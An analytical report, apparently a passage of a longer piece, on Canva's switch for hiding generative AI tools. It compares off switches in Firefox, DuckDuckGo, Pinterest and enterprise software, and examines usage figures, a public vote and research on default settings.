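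Canva's own decisions provide some evidence that customers are tired of generic AI-made material. CFi.CN reports that Canva has made templates more prominent in Cora so that AI-made designs don't all look alike. A company under pressure to grow would be unlikely to do this, or to call itself an anti-slop machine, unless it believed that many customers felt this way. There is less evidence that people want to hide the tools themselves. It consists mainly of Canva's reference to requests and of individual complaints, such as those on LinkedIn.

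### People who use and value the tools

The evidence that many people want the tools is much firmer. Two-thirds of paying users have tried them, and users of Canva AI 2.0 made three times as many designs as before. CFi.CN also reports that the share of work users publish has risen. That is a better sign than a count of uses, because people tend to publish what they are satisfied with. This claim still comes from Canva, which was promoting a new product at the time.

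Some customers have also described a benefit to their business, as the head of the jewellery company did during the 2024 price dispute. City AM reports that Salesforce, a large software company, has said using Canva cut its cost per design by 66%, but that figure covers all of Canva, not just the AI tools.

None of these figures separates trained designers from everyone else. Designers don't necessarily share one view of AI, since a freelancer who has to resize a campaign for ten social networks has as much reason as anyone to want help. Many probably accept AI for resizing and cutting out images but refuse it for coming up with ideas and drawing.

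The people who want every generative tool hidden are probably a minority of Canva's users, but they could number in the millions. Roughly 10 million paying users haven't tried the AI features. If one in ten of them wanted those features gone, that would be a million people, not counting anyone on the Free plan. The one in ten is an invented figure, and the true share could be much higher or lower. More people probably want less AI-made material in the library, since that group also includes people who like the tools but are tired of the results.

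### Does the switch come too late or do too little?

Foley (2026), in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, welcomed the news with the line "Finally, someone's recognised the backlash". The "finally" is fair, since Canva let administrators turn the tools off long before it gave individuals the same option. It probably took so long because Canva had not decided to offer a personal setting, although building one would still have taken some work.

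Users had to wait for the switch, but Canva's main competitors don't seem to have been quicker. The Design Tools' *Canva's AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes Canva's switch as the first working off switch for generative AI from any major design tool that had embraced AI.

The other criticism is that the settings do too little, because some AI tools and AI-made material remain. Canva responds by distinguishing between editing and creating, and it never promised a library free of AI.

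Canva has not directly answered the complaint about lateness. Obrecht's admission in December that Canva "probably jumped the gun a bit early" comes closest, but he was talking about releasing a product before it was good enough or cheap enough to run, not apologizing for putting AI in front of people who didn't want it.

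## How do off switches in other products work, and who uses them?

Canva's switch may be the first of its kind in a major design tool, but the web browser Firefox added one in February 2026, nearly nine months earlier. The search engine DuckDuckGo has a separate version without AI, and Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, lets people ask for fewer AI-made ones. Adobe, Optimizely (marketing software) and Articulate (software for building online courses) leave most of the control to administrators.

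The Adobe row describes the situation in September 2025, and the Pinterest row combines reports from October 2025 and November 2026. The information in the other rows is from 2026 or from undated help pages.

| Product | AI at the start | Who can change it | What happens to the tools | What stays on | Future AI features | Filter for AI-made content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | On | Each Free or Pro user | Disappear | Some editing tools, such as Background Remover | No promise reported | Partial, in a separate setting |
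| Firefox | Available | Each user | Disappear and stop working | Older machine learning, AI in extensions | Blocked too | None |
| DuckDuckGo's no-AI page | Off, but on in ordinary search | Each user | Disappear | Ordinary search | Kept off the page | For images, on by default |
| Pinterest | AI-made pictures appear | Each user, and parents for teenagers | Not applicable | AI-made pictures that Pinterest doesn't detect | Not applicable | Partial, by category |
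| Adobe | On | Setting in Acrobat, or administrators with enterprise contracts | Depends on the app or service | Generative tools in other apps | No promise reported | Not part of these controls |
| Optimizely | On | Administrators | Stop working | Machine learning | Covers listed features only | None |
| Articulate | On | Administrators | Stop working but stay visible | Everything else in the apps | No promise reported | None |

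### Firefox's switch and its exceptions

Firefox's switch is the closest to Canva's. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced it for version 148 of the desktop browser, due on 24 February. The switch covered five features at launch: translation, text descriptions for pictures in PDFs, suggested tab groups, summaries of links, and a chatbot in the sidebar. A user opens Settings, selects AI Controls and turns on "Block AI enhancements". The features and the pop-ups promoting them then disappear, and Firefox deletes any AI models it has downloaded, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*.

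Firefox's switch does two things that Canva's doesn't appear to do. It blocks AI features that Mozilla adds later, which matters because Mozilla keeps adding them. For example, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* describes Smart Window, an assistant that can work with a person's open tabs and browsing history, which Mozilla was still testing in September 2026. Firefox also allows exceptions, so someone can block everything and then set translation back to "Available". A Canva user who wants only Magic Write has to leave all the tools on.

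Like Canva, Mozilla limits its switch to generative AI and leaves out older machine learning that ranks, classifies or personalises. Translation is hard to classify. Mozilla's help page lists it as generative AI, so the switch hides it, but Mozilla's chief executive calls it machine learning and contrasts it with features that feel more generative. The disagreement does little harm in Firefox because anyone who misses translation can turn it back on. Canva could let users restore Magic Grab in the same way, and then it would matter less whether the tool counted as generative AI.

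Firefox's switch can't control AI on the websites a person visits, and extensions can still use outside AI services. Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for iOS* explains that a similar switch on iPhones covers page summaries and translation.

Some users objected when Mozilla promised a "kill switch" for AI in Firefox, before the switch existed. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* reports that one user said the company should stop calling its AI "opt-in", because anything people have to turn off is opt-out. In Firefox's menus, "Available" means that a person can see a feature and use it, and "Enabled" means that the person has opted in. Critics can therefore object that AI features appear without being requested, even though Mozilla doesn't make anyone use them.

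### Filtering at DuckDuckGo and Pinterest

DuckDuckGo lets people avoid its AI features by searching from a separate page, so they don't have to look for a setting. The page has the same search results but no AI answers and no buttons leading to the company's chatbot. It also turns on a filter for AI-made images, as DuckDuckGo's founder, Weinberg, explains in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*. A companion page shows AI answers more often and turns the filter off. People can also adjust each feature separately in the settings.

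Choosing DuckDuckGo's no-AI page turns off the AI tools and filters out AI-made content, which Canva controls in two separate places. This spares people the mistake of hiding the tools and assuming that the AI-made pictures have gone too. DuckDuckGo promises to keep the page free of AI as it adds features elsewhere, but says only that it filters images "as best we can".

Pinterest is a better comparison for Canva's AI content setting, because both companies have to find AI-made pictures among material from many sources. Pinterest introduced its control in October 2025. In the settings, under "Refine your recommendations" and then "GenAI interests", users choose which categories should show less AI. The first categories were beauty, art, fashion and home décor. *Pinterest’s ‘tuner’ lets you dial down the amount of AI content* (Welle, 2025) reports that the control works only on "eligible image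 Pins" (a Pin is a picture someone has posted or saved). Canva could usefully copy the choice by category, because a teacher may not care whether AI made a decorative border but still want a real photo of a volcano.

Pinterest can reduce only the AI-made pictures it recognises, and it didn't disclose its detection method when it announced the control, according to PPC Land. Its labels have already caused the kind of trouble that Canva's contributors might fear. 404 Media describes an artist, Zakuga, fighting to get an "AI modified" label removed, while other users complained that AI-made pictures flooded their feeds. A detector can mislabel human work while also missing AI-made pictures. Another artist, Eva Toorenent, spent a long time clearing out most of the AI-made pictures by telling Pinterest, one picture at a time, that she didn't want to see them.

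On 25 November 2026, six days after Canva's announcement, Anadolu Ajansı's *Pinterest'te ebeveynler, gençlere önerilen yapay zeka içeriklerinin miktarını ayarlayabilecek* reported that Pinterest had extended the control to parents, who could set how much AI-made content Pinterest recommends to their teenagers.

### Controls for administrators

Adobe Acrobat, which opens and edits PDFs, has a setting that turns off its generative features. In September 2025 Adobe had no equivalent that covered all its creative apps. A customer on a small team plan asked for one in *Admins need ability to turn off generative AI features* (bon74320621, 2025), a post on Adobe's forum. The customer pointed out that publishing companies may need such a control to comply with the law, for example to stop editors from plagiarising by accident or feeding unpublished text to an AI tool. Adobe's staff replied that organisations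 with enterprise contracts could disable particular services for groups of users, but the customer's company was too small for such a contract. Adobe passed the request on to its developers and may have acted on it since.

That reply shows why it matters that Canva gave Free users the switch. A freelance designer and a large publisher can have the same legal reason to avoid generative AI, but the publisher is much more likely to have an administrator and an enterprise contract.

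Optimizely's off switch covers nearly the same features as Canva's. A single setting turns off generative AI for the whole organisation and leaves other machine learning running. Optimizely's *Generative AI settings* explains that an administrator first has to remove everyone from the groups that can use Opal, the company's AI assistant, and that only Optimizely's support staff can turn generative AI back on. That restriction probably helps a company with a strict policy, since no one there can restore the tools by accident. It would work poorly for a personal setting, because people would hesitate to try a switch they couldn't reverse themselves.

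Articulate's basic setting disables the AI features but leaves their buttons on the screen. An administrator who wants the buttons removed has to send the company a request. Canva's switch hides the buttons, which is more useful to someone who finds the screen crowded. An advantage of Articulate's approach is that a course designer who clicks a disabled button learns that the tool exists and can ask the administrator for it. Articulate also tells customers that turning AI off doesn't change the price, so Canva isn't unusual in offering no discount.

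Opting out of AI can also mean losing other features. Сизов (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* that in early November 2026 Google told schools they could turn off its Gemini assistant, but would lose Google Search if they also turned off its other AI features. DuckDuckGo promptly offered to replace Google Search. Canva's users lose only the tools they choose to hide.

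### Products that refuse to add generative AI

Procreate, an iPad drawing app from the Australian company Savage Interactive, doesn't need an off switch. In August 2024 its chief executive, James Cuda, promised that the company would not put generative AI into its products. Many illustrators welcomed the promise, which means they don't have to wonder, as Canva's users do, which tools a setting covers and whether it will apply to tools added later.

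Procreate can promise not to add generative AI because its customers bought the app to draw. Canva's customers mostly want a finished poster or presentation, and tens of millions of them have used AI to get one. If Canva removed the AI tools for everyone, it would impose one group's preference on the others. A switch is the obvious compromise for such a mixed audience, although it doesn't assure users about what Canva will build next.

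Developers who reject AI still have to define what they are rejecting. The browser Waterfox won't include large language models, the software behind chatbots, because of the risk to people's privacy. Its developer, Kontos (2026), complained in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs* that some users thought this meant Waterfox opposed all AI. Kontos replied that AI research goes back decades and has produced many technologies that nobody can now avoid. Canva's critics and defenders have much the same argument about Background Remover.

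### How many people turn AI off?

Firefox has the best published figures. Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features in the months after the switch appeared. People were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, while most found translation useful.

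A small percentage of Firefox users can still be millions of people. The browser has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 2 million people blocked AI entirely and another 6 million blocked part of it.

The Next Web suggests that most people who said they wanted a switch either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. The figures can't show that, because nobody counted how many Firefox users had asked for the switch. Perhaps 1% of Firefox users wanted it badly, complained loudly and then used it. The writer Dash (2025) had predicted roughly this three months before the release, arguing that Mozilla should provide a button to shut off all AI features even though only a tiny percentage of people wanted one. Enzor-DeMeo also warns against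 taking the low figures as a sign that people like AI, and argues that the option to turn it off matters to people who never use that option.

Firefox's 1% would be 2.65 million of Canva's 265 million monthly users, though this is only an illustration. Canva's share could be higher because its generative tools are more conspicuous than Firefox's and closer to work that people may want to do themselves. It could also be lower, because Firefox users have chosen a less common browser and may be more willing than most people to change its settings.

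Visits to DuckDuckGo's no-AI page more than tripled after Google announced a search box redesigned around AI on 19 May 2026, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026). Over roughly the first ten days after the announcement, visits averaged about 84% above their earlier level. DuckDuckGo has published growth figures but no totals, so that could mean 8,400 more visits a day if the page used to get 10,000, or 840,000 more if it used to get a million. The figures show that interest in avoiding AI can jump when a large company makes AI harder to avoid, but not how many visitors looked once out of curiosity and left.

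### The January 2026 vote

DuckDuckGo also asked the public to vote for "Yes AI" or "No AI". It received 175,354 votes between 16 and 26 January 2026, and 90% were for "No AI", according to audience_mem in *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search*. The vote and the Firefox figures measure different things in different groups, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

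The voters were volunteers, and the way they found the vote made opponents of AI more likely to take part. Staff explain in DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales* that they had hidden a link to the vote on the no-AI page while testing a new design. Someone found the link and shared it on the social network Bluesky, and 10,000 votes arrived within an hour or two. Nearly 50,000 people had voted before the company promoted the vote. Many of the early voters must therefore have come from a page for people who avoid AI, or heard about the vote from someone who had been there.

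Support for "No AI" fell slightly as the vote spread. It was 93% on 21 January, after just over 85,000 votes, and 90% at the end, so only about 87% of the later votes can have been for "No AI". That is still a large majority, but the drop shows that the result depended partly on who had heard about the vote.

A small minority can easily win such a vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people hear about it, of whom 100,000 oppose AI in search and 900,000 don't mind it. If one in five opponents votes and one in 400 of the others does, there will be 20,000 votes against AI and 2,250 for it. About 90% of the votes would then be against AI, though only 10% of the group opposes it. More votes wouldn't correct this, because opponents would still be more likely to vote.

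Even a perfect sample of DuckDuckGo's users would not represent everyone who searches the web. The company had 0.78% of the search market in December 2025, according to Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?*, and attracts people who care about privacy. The vote also allowed only yes or no, so people who want AI for some things and not others couldn't say so. DuckDuckGo's staff say their own surveys found good feedback on its AI answers. Still, well over 150,000 votes came in against AI, enough for a company to take the group seriously.

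### Why the starting position matters

A default is the state a setting has until someone changes it, and people tend to keep it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default had an average effect of d = 0.68. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

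For a choice between yes and no, a standard formula converts d into a ratio of odds:

odds ratio = e^(πd/√3) = e^1.23 ≈ 3.4

If 40% of people choose an option when they have to ask for it, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Making it the default would, with an average effect, multiply those odds by 3.4 to about 2.3. About 70% of people would then choose the option, even though what it offers hasn't changed.

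The effect of defaults varied widely between studies. Most found that defaults worked, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that it was what they already had. Both could apply to Canva, where a new user may reasonably assume that the company recommends the tools on the screen. People also keep defaults to avoid the effort of finding the right page to change them.

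The average doesn't apply directly to a setting inside a menu. For Firefox, it would imply that about 3% of users, instead of 1%, would have AI blocked if Mozilla blocked it by default. That is surely far too low, because many people would never open the settings to turn AI on. Much of the research on defaults involves choices that people are shown, such as a form with a box already ticked, whereas a software setting can affect people who don't know there is a choice.

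### What low use of Canva's switch would mean

To use the switch, a person has to want the tools hidden, know that the switch exists, and get round to changing it. The usage figure combines all three. These invented cases, each with 1,000 users, end with the same result:

| Users who want the tools hidden | Of those, know about the switch | Of those, turn the tools off | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
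| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 1% |

In the first case, very few users want the tools hidden, and all of them have turned them off. In the last, one user in five wants the tools hidden, but 95% of those users still see them. If Canva reported that 1% of users had turned the tools off, nobody outside the company could tell which case was true.

Canva's switch is probably easier to miss than Firefox's. Mozilla put its switch under a heading with "AI" in its name and promoted it for months, while Canva put its switch on a page called Permissions, where few people would think to look. Low use at Canva would therefore be weaker evidence of low demand than low use at Firefox.

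The company could test whether people leave the tools on because they don't want the switch or because they don't know about it. It could show the switch to one random group of users when they sign in, but not to another, and compare how many in each group turn the tools off and keep them off for a month. A large difference would mean that many people had wanted the switch but hadn't found it.

DuckDuckGo's no-AI page faces a similar obstacle. MacRumors notes that Apple's devices let people choose DuckDuckGo as their default search engine, but not its no-AI page. People who want that page every time have to open it themselves or, in Chrome and Firefox on a computer, install an extension. Some who would prefer it will use ordinary search because that opens first.

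### The case for leaving AI on

The same reasoning also supports leaving Canva's AI tools on by default. If they were off, low use wouldn't prove that people didn't want them, because many would never discover them. Most of Canva's users have no design training. Someone struggling to shorten a caption is unlikely to look for a writing tool on the Permissions page, whereas someone annoyed by a button at least knows what to look for.

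Leaving AI on by default probably also means that fewer people have to change a setting. About 80 million people have used Canva's AI features, and each of them would have had to turn the tools on first if they were off by default. If as many as one in five of Canva's 265 million monthly users wanted the tools hidden, 53 million people would have to turn them off. The comparison is rough because it counts someone who tried Magic Write once the same as someone who depends on it, and it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. But the gap is wide enough to make "on" a defensible default.

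Most of the tools also do nothing until a person asks, so a user who ignores Magic Write just has an extra button on the screen. The argument is weaker for features that work in the background, such as the "About Me" page that Canva AI 2.0 builds from a person's designs, and Canva could reasonably ask before turning those on.

Canva could ask each new user whether to show its generative AI tools instead of choosing a default. Many people would click through the question without reading it, and its wording would influence the rest, but everyone would at least see that they have a choice.

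Library searches are a separate case because AI-made pictures appear there without anyone asking for them. That is a good reason to make the AI content setting easier to find, but turning it on for everyone would be riskier. If Canva wrongly classifies an illustrator's work as AI-made, the illustrator loses few views while few users filter their searches, but could lose nearly all of them if every search were filtered.
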